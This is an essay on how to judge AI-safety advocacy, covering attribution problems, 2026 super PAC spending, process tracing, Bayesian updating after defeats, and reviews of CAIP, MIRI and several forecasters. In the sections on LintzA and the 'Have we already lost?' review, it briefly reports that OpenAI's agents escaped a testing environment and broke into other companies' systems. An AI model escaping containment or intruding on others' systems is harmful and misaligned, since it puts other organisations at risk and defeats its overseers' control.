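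*Warning shots* argues more hopefully that smaller incidents combined with public statements by experts can be enough. Events in the second half of 2026 partly support this. The Hugging Face break-in was far from a catastrophe, yet it contributed to several bills, a hearing and a voluntary accord. It did not lead to a federal law within five months, so an advocate who expects the next incident to produce one should be able to explain what will be different.

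*Preparing for a warning shot* suggests making predictions and commitments in advance, which would make it harder to exaggerate an ambiguous event or explain it away. In January 2027, a safety group could publish a list of which incidents would justify emergency powers and which would not. It could also follow Leicht's advice and pay for investigators who can establish quickly whether AI played a part in an attack. Those investigators would be useful to police forces and insurers even in a year without a disaster.

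## How can anyone tell whether a campaign worked?

Most claims that advocacy worked come from people judging their own efforts, and nobody knows what would have happened without those efforts. The same is true of the people who said that emergency planning had helped them respond to the Hugging Face break-in, though they may well be right.

### Why advocacy is hard to measure

Hjort and colleagues could measure the effect of a briefing because each Brazilian mayor made a separate decision. An advocate in Washington could brief a random half of congressional offices, but all members vote on the same bill, which passes or fails once.

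Many people also work on the same decision. When the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, Republican governors, bereaved parents and Steve Bannon's audience could each say the moratorium would have survived without them. If removing it took all of them, each claim is true. A funder who adds up such claims will count one victory several times.

Results can take years. A group that spends three years getting officials used to an idea may close just before somebody else gets it passed. Opponents also respond to whatever seems to be working. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Adam Kovacevich, who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks investors created Leading the Future because Anthropic was supporting state AI laws. If he is right, the campaign for those laws succeeded but also gave its supporters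 a much richer opponent.

Groups that depend on donors have a strong incentive to claim credit. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, recalls that Fairshake, a super PAC network backed by cryptocurrency companies, said Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio was leaving "thanks to our efforts" after he lost his seat in 2024. The industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning in 2026, but he won, and Fairshake said much less about that result.

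AI groups behaved similarly. On election day, Curi (2026) predicted in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that every faction would claim its victories and explain away its losses. Within days, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although most of the Republicans it had backed had lost. Leading the Future, which had lost every close general-election race it entered, said it was committed to several election cycles.

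### Judging the organisation instead of the project

In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued that funders were judging advocacy by methods designed for services. A clinic that treats twice as many patients has probably done about twice as much good. In politics, more activity doesn't reliably produce more results, and a tactic that worked last year may fail this year because opponents have learned to counter it.

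Teles and Schmitt therefore wanted funders to judge organisations more than single projects. A good advocacy organisation reads a changing situation correctly, drops tactics that have stopped working and has the trust of people it will need later. These strengths show over many campaigns, because a group can win or lose a particular campaign for reasons unrelated to its skill.

Teles and Schmitt called evaluation a craft. The evaluator has to know the politics well enough to weigh accounts from people who saw only part of what happened and want to look good. They thought choosing an evaluator with good judgement mattered more than choosing a method.

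In a later interview, published as Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, they put even more weight on luck. Teles imagines a polluter playing Russian roulette every day with a 20,000-chamber gun, until one day the chamber is loaded. Advocates supply the bullet, which matters a great deal on that day, but they have little control over when it comes. People who have just seen a bill pass therefore tend to give too much credit to the strategy behind it.

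Schmitt and Teles both wanted funders to spend more on lasting organisations and less on short campaigns. Schmitt objected to donors who want proof beforehand that a project will succeed within two or three years. Teles suggested borrowing the army's "after-action report", in which a unit routinely reviews what it did, whether or not it won. He also warned that once a donor starts looking at a group's internal measurements, the measurements tend to become an audit and staff stop using them to learn.

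Outsiders can't check the "trained judgement" that their approach relies on. An evaluator with good connections in Washington may simply prefer groups whose staff have them too. The approach also suits older policy areas better than AI, where few organisations have a ten-year record and many funders think they have less than ten years to act.

A group could use forecasts to check part of this judgement. Every three months, it could write down which senators it expects to co-sponsor its bill, which amendments will fail and what the White House will do. After two years it might have 50 forecasts, enough to show whether it predicts political events better than an informed outsider, even if Congress passed nothing.

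### Tracing one law back to its causes

Illinois put an independent audit requirement into its frontier AI law after California had dropped one. Suppose a safety group says its work caused this. Two methods from social science could test that claim, and they need different evidence.

In *process tracing*, researchers break the claim that a campaign worked into steps and work out what evidence each step would have left. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted such evidence by how much it can prove. Failing a *hoop test* rules a claim out, but passing doesn't prove it. A *smoking gun* strongly supports a claim, but a claim can be true without one. A *straw in the wind* only slightly strengthens or weakens a claim.

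| Evidence about the Illinois audit clause | Type of test | If the evaluator finds it | If the evaluator looks and it isn't there |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group contacted the sponsor before the clause appeared in a draft | Hoop test | The claim survives, and so do rival claims | The claim is almost certainly false |
| The first draft with the clause copies the group's own wording | Smoking gun | Strong support | Some doubt |
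| The sponsor publicly thanks the group | Straw in the wind | Slight support | Slight doubt |

Probability shows why these differ. Suppose the evaluator begins by giving the claim a 20% chance of being true. If it is true, the group's wording would appear in the draft 60% of the time. If it is false, the wording would still appear 5% of the time, perhaps because the sponsor and the group had both copied California's vetoed bill. Finding the wording raises the chance that the claim is true to:

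(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 75%

Searching for this evidence and not finding it lowers the chance that the claim is true to about 10%. A public thank-you is much weaker evidence, because sponsors thank nearly everyone. If a thank-you would come 50% of the time when the claim is true and 40% of the time when it is false, receiving one raises the chance only from 20% to 24%.

*Contribution analysis* suits a broader claim, such as the claim that the group helped get the whole law passed. Thomas Delahais describes the method in a chapter of *Theories of Change in Reality* (Koleros, Adrien and Tyrrell, 2024), using an evaluation of two forestry research centres. Logging in the Congo Basin had become more sustainable over 20 years, and everyone involved agreed that research was not the main reason. The evaluators started with the timber companies whose practices had changed. They then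 identified who had influenced those companies, including customers, governments, donors and campaigners, and only then asked where research could have had an influence.

In Illinois the evaluator would start with the legislators who voted for the law. Other causes may also have helped it pass, since Mythos had alarmed officials that spring, California had already passed a similar law, and some companies may have decided not to fight. Delahais calls causes that are enough only in combination a "causal package". To show that the group belonged to the package, the evaluator would need to find something the other causes don't explain. For example, legislators frightened by Mythos might say they had no idea what to require until the group showed them how an audit would work. The law's opponents and legislators who never met the group would be especially useful to interview, because they have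 no reason to flatter it.

Delahais says that an evaluator can only raise or lower confidence in such a claim. Neither method shows how many percentage points the group added to the law's chance of passing, a figure needed to estimate marginal value. The evaluator could separately ask a dozen people from different sides to estimate that figure and report how far apart their answers are.

### Numbers that mislead

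Between grant reports, groups track what they can count. Teles calls many of these counts "vanity metrics", such as downloads of a report or reposts on social media. A useful check is to ask whether the number would have risen even if the campaign were failing. Meeting counts do poorly on this check, because a lobbyist whom nobody believes can still get plenty of meetings.

Expressions of support are a little better as evidence, but officials can often give them without committing to anything. The 112 British lawmakers who backed ControlAI's campaign were not obliged to vote for anything. Co-sponsorship is also weak evidence when everyone knows the bill won't pass, and a list of supporters may only reflect how much the campaign spent on advertising.

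Officials are less likely to make sacrifices for a campaign that is failing, so those sacrifices are good evidence that a campaign is working. A committee chair might give a bill one of the few hearing slots before a recess, or a senator might vote against a donor's wishes. An aide who calls the group with an unprompted question shows trust that accepting a meeting request does not. Changes to a bill's text are also good evidence, because anyone can compare two drafts. In elections, the most popular measure is the share of races won, which can be badly misleading, as the 2026 midterms show.

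### What $72.3 million bought in 2026

AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million on the 2026 congressional elections, according to Gage, who used figures from November 6. Groups that favoured regulation spent $44.4 million of that, and Leading the Future's side spent $27.9 million. A rival tracker put the total at $79 million across 68 seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The totals depend on which committees count as AI groups, and the lower one uses a list that Transformer's staff compiled (*About This Tracker*).

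Estimates for a single race can differ more. Gage found in federal filings that Leading the Future spent $3.2 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican who ran for the Senate in South Carolina and lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, gives nearly $4.1 million in AI money, and Stan gives $4.8 million.

Two groups campaigned against candidates they considered too close to the AI industry. Tomorrow Together chose six Republicans, and Guardrails Alliance chose four Republicans and a Democrat. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so the groups targeted ten people in total, and all ten lost. The table shows the general-election races that Gage names for the main groups.

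| Group | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow Together | Opposed 6 Republicans | All 6 lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed 4 Republicans and 1 Democrat | All 5 lost |
| Public First | Backed 4 Democrats | All 4 won |
| Public First | Backed 5 Republicans | 4 lost, 1 won |
| Leading the Future | Backed 3 Republicans in close races | All 3 lost |

Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans that night. Outside California and Nebraska, these groups' lists cover 17 different races, each between a Democrat and a Republican, and the Democrat won all 17. Someone who knew only the candidates' parties could have predicted every one of those results, so a donor can't conclude from this table that attacking the industry wins elections or that backing safety-minded Republicans fails to.

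The perfect record is also less surprising than it looks. If each of the ten targets had a 95% chance of losing anyway, and their results were independent, all ten would lose 60% of the time. If each had an 80% chance, all ten would lose 11% of the time. A national swing makes candidates of one party lose together, so the chance of all ten losing was higher than these figures. Gage gives the same warning about the wave.

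Two races are more informative than the others because party explains them less well. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, so in this race the wave favoured the industry's candidate. In California's 34th district, Guardrails Alliance opposed Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman, who lost to the democratic socialist Angela Gonzales-Torres. A swing from Republicans to Democrats can't explain his defeat, though a swing to the left among Democrats might. This is only one race, but it is the best single piece of evidence that Guardrails Alliance's ads had an effect.

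Public First and Leading the Future spent more than $50 million, but Curi found that their ads largely avoided AI. Even if those ads won votes, they don't show that voters reward or punish a position on AI. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together campaigned on AI, so their campaigns would be a better test of the issue if somebody separated their effect from that of the wave.

### Why win rates reward picking favourites

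A national swing between parties can't distort the result of a primary, because the candidates all belong to the same party. CNBC reported that by July, 25 of the 26 Leading the Future candidates who had faced primary voters had won, and Public First's candidates had won 10 of their 11 races.

These figures mostly show how well each network picked candidates. In the March primaries, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann in Texas. Both won more than half the vote, which is what a candidate there needs to avoid a run-off, so neither race was close. All three of Public First's Texas candidates went to run-offs. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* observes that Public First spent where it might change the result, and so gave up the chance to boast of a big win.

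Fairshake's record shows how much backing favourites can inflate a win rate. It claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, about 92%. By White's count, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites and ten of the 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5 million went to support the losing side.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one super PAC backs ten candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning without its help. It will probably win almost every race but have very little effect on the results. A second super PAC backs ten candidates who each have a 40% chance and raises that chance to 46%. It should expect to lose more than half its races, but it adds 0.6 of a seat on average.

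### A comparison that would separate the money from the wave

The simplest comparison is between Republicans the groups attacked and similar Republicans they left alone. If the first set lost six points compared with the previous election and the second lost five and a half, the estimated effect of the ads is about half a point. The two sets must have similar forecasts just before the ads begin, because groups choose targets who look weak. Even then, other spending makes the effect of the ads hard to isolate. In Husted's race, most of that $64 million of cryptocurrency money supported him, while the Democratic Party put its full effort into defeating him.

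A randomized trial would be more convincing. Before the 2028 election, a group could list 20 close districts and advertise in ten chosen at random. But 20 districts are too few. If the swing has a standard deviation of five points across districts, the difference between the two sets of ten will have a standard error of 5 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 2.2 points. An effect smaller than four or five points would be hard to distinguish from chance, and few ads have an effect that large.

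The group would learn more by randomising which neighbourhoods within each district see its ads. Guardrails Alliance spent its money on digital ads, YouTube and streaming television (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*), all of which can be targeted by neighbourhood. With 400 neighbourhoods in each half, the same formula gives a standard error of about 0.35 points. That figure is optimistic, because neighbouring areas tend to move together and people see ads away from home, but the design could still detect an effect of one point. Campaign managers would dislike having to withhold ads from half of the group's chosen voters in a close race.

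### New York's 12th district

The most expensive AI contest of 2026 was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and super PACs that favour regulation spent about $19 million supporting him. Micah Lasher won, leading Bores 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

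By win rate, this was a victory for Leading the Future and a defeat for the safety groups. But Rogelberg notes that observers expected Lasher to win and that the former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million in support. Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores and told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". If he keeps that promise, the industry spent $8 million without gaining a vote against regulation.

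Nobody can say how the vote would have gone without the money. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Bores became nationally known as Leading the Future's main target. The attacks therefore probably lost Bores some votes but also brought in attention, donors and much of the $19 million. They may even have made the race closer.

Winning the seat may have mattered less to both networks than influencing other politicians. Kovacevich thinks such spending is partly a signal to them. Leading the Future wanted politicians to see what happens to people who write AI laws, and Public First wanted them to see that such people get help. Both sides could claim to have sent the right message. WYSU (2026) quotes the losing side's statement that AI's "oligarchs" had instead learned "just how ready people are to push back".

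An evaluator could test whether the signal frightened legislators by looking at those who had not yet taken a position. If it did, those facing a primary should have become slower to sponsor AI bills after June 23 than those about to retire. The little evidence available is mixed. The FRONTIER Act, which appeared a month after the primary, kept the June draft's sponsors but gained no new ones.

The contest may have had a larger effect on the industry's spending. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge suggests that the New York fight, together with public anger at AI, pushed the industry out of public view. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly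 not working. If safety groups did drive their opponents out of close races, that could matter more than one House seat. But Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank and may be saving it for 2028.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), the Washington group that Green-Lowe ran, had no election results or laws to cite as evidence that its campaign had worked. It lobbied Congress for about two years and closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. Its main proposal was a federal licensing system for advanced AI, with independent auditors, stronger hardware security, changes to liability law and emergency powers. Staff knew this was ambitious, so they also drafted narrower bills on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and planning by frontier developers.

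CAIP held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, or about four a week. Its eight briefings reached over 150 staffers, and it organised an event at which researchers from around the country demonstrated AI risks to people from Congress. It publicly endorsed about a dozen bills. Its former staff also pointed to some results:

- Three congressional offices accepted its edits to draft bills. One edit gave a safety office more power, and another protected the financial independence of safety officials.
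- Three sponsors quoted CAIP when they announced their bills.
- It was the only listed endorser of a 2024 bill on screening orders for synthetic DNA.
- Representative Tom Kean Jr., whom it had endorsed, sent AI companies questions that echoed a CAIP questionnaire.

One former staff member admitted that nobody really knew what difference all this had made. The edits are the best evidence, because an evaluator could compare the drafts and ask the aides why they changed them, but the value of the edits still depends on whether the bills pass. Kean's letter is weak evidence, since similar wording can come from a shared source. Being the only endorser of a bill is hard to interpret, because it might mean that CAIP saw something others had missed or that hardly anyone cared about the bill.

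People who knew CAIP disagreed about why funders stopped paying for it. Some blamed CAIP itself. It had hired too fast, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders disagreed about how to pursue its mission, and two members of the founding team left early. Several people familiar with funders' thinking told the former staff member that these problems mattered more than a general dislike of advocacy.

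Its defenders also blamed the funders. By one rough estimate, direct advocacy received about 2.5% of AI safety spending, or $20 million a year. Groups that favoured regulation spent more than twice that amount on the 2026 elections. Some funders avoided organisations whose main activity was lobbying, partly because gifts to them aren't tax-deductible for American donors. Defenders also argued that funders employed far more people from academic research than from politics, and that they preferred work with immediate, countable results.

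By Teles and Schmitt's standard, the staffing problems count heavily against CAIP because they concern the organisation's basic skill, though its move to narrower bills shows some ability to adapt. Timing also matters a lot. CAIP spent two years preparing for a political opening and closed about a year before one came, with Mythos, the rogue agents and a new set of federal bills.

CAIP may have influenced the FRONTIER Act, whose outside checks and emergency power resemble its proposals. The resemblance is weak evidence, though, because many people had proposed the same things. An evaluator could compare CAIP's model bill with early drafts of the Act and ask the sponsors' staff whether any of them had attended CAIP's briefings. The findings would come too late to save CAIP, but they would help the next group that asks a funder to pay for lobbying.

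### How funders judge policy grants

Funders of AI safety rarely explain why they turn an advocacy group down. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), long one of the largest, has said that AI policy has become too adversarial for it to be fully open without undermining its partners' work. Critics reply that applicants can see which groups get no money but have to guess why.

An Open Philanthropy staff member, speaking personally while CAIP was still new, described what a good policy grant looks like. Open Philanthropy had backed the Institute for Progress and the policy writer Samuel Hammond because both understood the technical problems and had a record of getting ideas across to the right people. The staff member cared less about what kind of advocacy a group chose than whether it was good at it. Former congressional aides should meet with aides, for instance, and gifted writers should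 write. The staff member also thought groups should avoid making needless enemies or winning quickly with arguments that would later fall apart.

The same staff member thought CAIP was doing good work and improving quickly, though it had little track record. Open Philanthropy has published no grant to CAIP, but this doesn't contradict the praise, because the staff member also said that far more projects deserved enthusiasm than deserved Open Philanthropy's money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large AI safety funder, gave to CAIP more than once. So a group's closure is poor evidence that the people who knew it thought it had failed.

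Funders had two particular worries about advocacy. The first was that a weak group uses up officials' limited time and patience, leaving less for a better group. CAIP's supporters answered that a good meeting makes an office more interested in the next one, and that Representative Bill Foster attended other AI safety events after speaking at theirs. Either effect is possible, depending on the quality of the meeting. The second worry was that advocacy can do harm, for example by making AI a partisan issue or helping to pass a bad law that lasts. A failed research paper usually wastes only money, so it is reasonable to hold lobbyists to a higher standard. It is less clear how much higher, and no funder has published evidence on the question.

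Some critics also suspected that donors' financial ties to AI companies made them slow to fund pressure on those companies. One of these critics thought the effect was unconscious and did not doubt the funders' sincerity. Nobody has shown that these ties affected a decision about CAIP, and Open Philanthropy did support Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for rules that companies dislike.

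These methods rely on trained judgement, as Teles and Schmitt recommended, so they are just as hard for outsiders to check. Funders could check their own judgement by writing down what they expect each borderline applicant to achieve in two years, then following up on both the groups they funded and the groups they rejected. If rejected groups that found money elsewhere do just as well as the funded ones, the funding threshold is probably in the wrong place.

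## When should a theory of change be revised or dropped?

An organisation that checks its forecasts will find that some were wrong. It then has to decide whether to repair its strategy, shelve it or leave it alone, depending on what went wrong. The campaign for the incident-reporting law could go wrong in three ways.

A step in a theory of change may fail even though the goal still makes sense. For example, a group's staff might brief a committee's aides for a year, but the aides never write a reporting duty into a bill. The group may need only a new sponsor or a better argument.

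A plan may stop working because political circumstances change, as when a group has a bill ready and a keen sponsor, but the sponsor loses an election. The plan was reasonable when the group made it and could work again under another Congress, so the group should keep its draft up to date instead of starting over.

The goal itself may be wrong. Congress could pass the reporting law and companies could obey it, but the most dangerous failures might be ones that companies never notice and so never report. Better lobbying would only have produced the same ineffective law sooner, so the group has to choose a different policy, such as outside testing.

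After a loss, a group is tempted to blame circumstances, since that would mean nobody made a mistake and nothing has to change, while its critics are tempted to blame the strategy. If the group wrote down its theory of change beforehand, both sides can check which steps it expected to be hard.

### How much one defeat shows

Suppose a group is 60% confident that its strategy for passing the law is sound. Most bills fail, so this one has a 70% chance of failing this year even if the strategy is sound, and a 90% chance if it isn't. The bill fails. The group's confidence should now be:

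(0.6 × 0.7) ÷ (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 54%

A six-point drop in confidence is probably much smaller than the one the staff feel the next morning. The drop is small because the bill was likely to fail whether or not the strategy was sound. A win would have been much more informative, raising their confidence to 82%, because an unsound strategy rarely produces one.

On the same figures, a second defeat would lower confidence to 48% and a third to 41%, but it would take eight to bring it below 20%. Confidence should fall even more slowly if the defeats share a cause. Several AI bills stalled in September 2026 while the same Speaker and president opposed new rules, so together they should count as little more than one defeat.

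How a bill fails can be better evidence about a strategy than the fact that it failed. If a group's strategy is to win over Republican senators, the lack of a Republican co-sponsor is a more useful signpost than the bill's defeat. The group might expect a 30% chance of having no Republican co-sponsor by March if the strategy is sound and a 90% chance if it isn't. Having none would then cut its confidence that the strategy is sound from 60% to 33%.

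All these figures are guesses, and a group that dislikes the answer can find reasons to change them, so it should write them down before the vote.

### A plan from 2024, judged in April 2026

Few people in AI safety have published a review of a strategy they helped carry out. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts by an AI safety researcher on the forum LessWrong, is one such review. In the series, "lost" means that catastrophe has become likely and largely beyond the AI safety community's control.

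The plan, as the author understood it in 2024, had three stages. The first was to buy time, mainly through *responsible scaling policies*, in which companies promise to stop developing more powerful models if tests show dangerous abilities they can't yet manage. The second was to build AI systems strong enough to double or triple the pace of safety research but weak enough to control. The third, which people had worked on least, was to use these systems to develop technical and policy solutions. A commenter objected that this was only the plan of the circle around Constellation, an AI safety research centre, and that others had worked to keep different plans alive.

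By April 2026 the author thought several parts had gone badly:

- Voluntary commitments looked unlikely to hold. Most other companies' policies were weaker than Anthropic's, and Anthropic had loosened its own. This was a failed step, and the author had helped to propose it.
- Ambitious technical research had mostly not paid off, including attempts to work out what happens inside a model. This was also a failed step.
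- AI was progressing fast enough that almost complete automation of coding by 2028 was possible, and the American government openly opposed "AI safety". Both were changes in the surroundings.
- Most of the field's talent had gone to Anthropic. Here the plan had worked as intended, but the author feared that the community no longer had an independent existence. (A commenter called that an exaggeration.) This is the closest of the four to a wrong goal.

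The author still answered no to the question in the title. Public scepticism about AI had lasted, government testing institutes had survived, and Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI. Models like Mythos had also made the danger concrete, and people reason better about concrete dangers than abstract ones.

Events changed some of these judgements within eight months. The point about Mythos held up well, since tests of that model helped bring about the executive order in June. The view of the administration now looks too gloomy, because by December the White House was asking companies for outside audits, though only voluntary ones.

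The verdict on voluntary commitments needs to be amended more than reversed. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, which shows that a company can restrain itself. But it paused amid public alarm, after its agents had broken into other companies' systems, whereas the 2024 plan relied on a test result to trigger a pause before anything went wrong.

Some of the author's optimism also looks less justified now. In April the author saw no sign of models pursuing their own goals or deliberately sabotaging their developers' work, and took this as evidence that simple control methods had lasted longer than some people expected. The break-ins that summer make those methods look weaker, although they weren't sabotage of that kind. The author also thought Anthropic's success had made it more plausible that a careful company could hold a lead of six months to a year, but CA23's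 later estimate was less than a month.

The author's hope that European governments might act independently of Washington remains mostly untested. When a commenter asked what a European leader could do to slow an American company, the best suggestion was that the Netherlands could withhold the equipment Taiwan uses to make advanced chips. No European government has tried anything so drastic over AI risk.

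An organisation that read only the pessimistic posts and left Washington in April would have missed the most active six months of AI policy since 2023.

### The flipped game board of early 2025

Eight days after Trump's second inauguration, LintzA (2025), in *The Game Board has been Flipped*, argued that recent developments had made many AI governance strategies obsolete. The main developments were Trump's return and a growing belief that AI as capable as people might be only a few years away. DeepSeek's cheap, strong model also suggested that the American lead over China was smaller than people had thought.

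LintzA concluded that some kinds of work had become less promising, including lobbying the EU and Britain, seeking a national law like SB 1047, and appealing to the American left in the near term. LintzA also thought that public communication, demonstrations of dangerous abilities, proposals that suited Trump's allies, and jobs inside AI companies had become more promising. One commenter disagreed about the jobs, because researchers outside the companies seemed better placed to do research.

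The advice about demonstrations was the most successful, as the White House's reaction to Mythos showed. LintzA was also right that European governments would retreat for fear of American retaliation. The advice about a national law has been less successful, because members of both parties introduced a bill stronger than SB 1047 in July 2026, though Congress hasn't passed it.

LintzA expected fewer warning incidents because companies would keep their most capable models to themselves. But the incident that most alarmed Congress that summer began when OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment. LintzA had also complained that mainstream discussion of AI left out extinction. By September 2026, *AI 185 Preference Cascade* described a rush of people admitting they thought AI might kill everyone.

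As part of its argument, LintzA gave the Democrats a 70% chance of winning the House in 2026 and a 20% chance of winning the Senate. They won both. The *Brier score* is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. LintzA scores 0.09 for the House and 0.64 for the Senate, an average of 0.365. A forecast of 50% for both would have scored 0.25.

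That result is only weak evidence about LintzA's judgement. One national swing decided both chambers, so this is closer to one test than two, and events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. The odds were still useful, because LintzA rightly concluded from them that the movement should avoid alienating the left even while it courted the right. A reader who remembered only that politics had changed drastically might have dropped Democratic contacts whose party was about to control both chambers.

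### Why MIRI changed course

MIRI, the Berkeley non-profit behind the November 2026 advertising campaign against superintelligence, has changed strategy more often than almost any other group in AI safety. Its changes include examples of all three reasons for revision.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the organisation was working instead on how to make such an AI safe.

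In 2017 MIRI began a new programme of technical research. In December 2020 it announced that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. They spent the next two years looking for another plan.

In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI explained that it had shifted its priorities from research to policy and public communication in 2023 because it thought technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time. GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of its staff expected, but the public and policymakers had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had predicted. At a Senate forum in 2023, for example, Chuck Schumer opened by asking those present for their probability of doom. MIRI still considered policy work very unlikely to save humanity, but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to.

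MIRI now aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Its fallback is an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project if governments later decide they must.

The update included a dissent from a staff member, Lisa Thiergart. She thought MIRI's advantage lay in research, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators, government scientists and company leaders would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She also doubted that regulation would make much progress within one to three years. Almost three years later, Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, although three states have. The role of test results in 2026 also supports her view.

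MIRI also has evidence in its favor. Its book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached a wide audience in 2025, and MIRI (2025) also listed among its work a draft treaty, frequent talks with policymakers in Washington and testimony to the Canadian House of Commons. According to *MIRI Newsletter 125*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares had briefed Senator Bernie Sanders on superintelligence by spring 2026. That September, Sanders and Greg Casar proposed to ban it and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported. British legislators had their own bill, which Perrigo (2026) covered in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

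The briefing came before Sanders's bill, so it could have influenced him, but many other people were also warning about superintelligence by then. Politicians have clearly listened more than MIRI expected in 2020, but that is still far from producing a worldwide halt.

Nobody knows what the abandoned research would have produced. One commenter on the 2024 update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, and argued that a field can look hopeless until somebody finds the right concepts. Another thought MIRI was risking its credibility, because if it said that making AI safe is extremely hard and researchers then seemed to make progress, people might stop believing its other warnings too.

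### Scoring Leicht's forecasts

Leicht's February 2025 essay *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* described the experts' loss of standing and warned advocates against several tempting strategies. Those warnings were based on forecasts that can now be compared with events.

| What Leicht expected | What had happened by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats would not make AI safety a priority in 2026 | They were preparing bills on independent testing and liability | Contradicted |
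| Nor would they in 2028 | Likely candidates had begun to take positions | Untested |
| State laws would have little effect on how companies develop AI | Three states had frontier laws, with little known effect on companies' conduct | Untested |
| Backing state laws would set back the wider agenda | The laws drew rich opponents but became the basis of a federal bill | Contradicted so far |
| Alliances against data centres would bring quick wins that did lasting damage | Voters backed most restrictions, and the damage is unknown | Untested |

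Leicht saw "notably little hope" that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in either election year. Days after the midterms, AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reported that Democrats planned to require independent tests of advanced models and define when companies are liable for harm. Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's newly elected senator, had campaigned for an agency to police AI developers. In October, Democratic committee leaders had asked five companies to report cases where their AI acted in ways its designers did not intend.

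These are plans, and Schumer's stated priority was electricity bills. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* reported before the election that some in the party feared losing more support in Silicon Valley. *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures* (Haven, 2026) warns that both parties have a long habit of giving in to the industry. If the testing bills never reach a vote, the forecast will look better than it does now.

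Leicht's error was partly bad luck. Nobody could have known in February 2025 that AI agents would break into companies eighteen months later, and Leicht allowed that a large accident might change the politics. Others made the same mistake with more information. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* quotes an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group who expected AI to be "background music" in that year's politics.

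But luck doesn't explain all of it, because Democrats were already benefiting from anger about data centres in November 2025, before Mythos or the break-ins. The Nation (2025) credits that anger with helping the party in New Jersey, where Mikie Sherrill promised to freeze electricity rates, and in Virginia, where Abigail Spanberger promised to make data centres "pay their own way". Leicht had correctly observed that voters didn't rank AI safety highly, but had not foreseen that they would care about AI because of their electricity bills. A year later Leicht was making that argument, having revised one step of the forecast and kept the rest.

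Leicht thought it very unlikely that "Texas legislation will meaningfully shape the nature of the singularity", and was just as sceptical about another fight in California. That may still be right about the laws' direct effect, given how little SB 53 requires. But Leicht underrated state laws as leverage in negotiations. Congress offered safety rules in the June bargain partly because the states had laws to give up.

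Leicht was right that state laws would provoke opponents. Leading the Future may be one result. Trump's December 2025 order also told officials to withhold federal money from states that regulate AI, according to Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026). The backlash was expensive, but so far it has not led to the laws' repeal or stopped federal bills from copying them.

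The warning about data centres is the hardest to judge. Leicht feared that joining campaigns against them would tie safety advocates to unpopular left-wing policies. That part was wrong, because majorities in both parties oppose data centres near their homes. The larger claim was that joining would make it harder for advocates to pass the rules they cared about. Testing this would require comparing safety groups that joined the campaigns with similar groups that stayed out, in 2027 or later, when Congress votes on those rules.

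The essay gave no probabilities, which limits what anyone can learn from it. "Little hope" could mean a 5% chance or a 25% chance. If the unlikely outcome then happened, the forecast would have been a serious mistake at 5% but an ordinary one at 25%.

### What it costs to change and to stay

MIRI's history illustrates some of the difficulties of changing strategy. Replying to a post by Roko, a member of its communications team said that MIRI had seemed quiet in 2024 largely because of the work involved in making the shift. A commenter on MIRI's announcement noted that people hired to do research may lack the skills for outreach. Some researchers left, and in comments on a newsletter from MIRI (2024), one person trying to continue the departed researchers' line of work reported that it had small grants and no new institution to house it.

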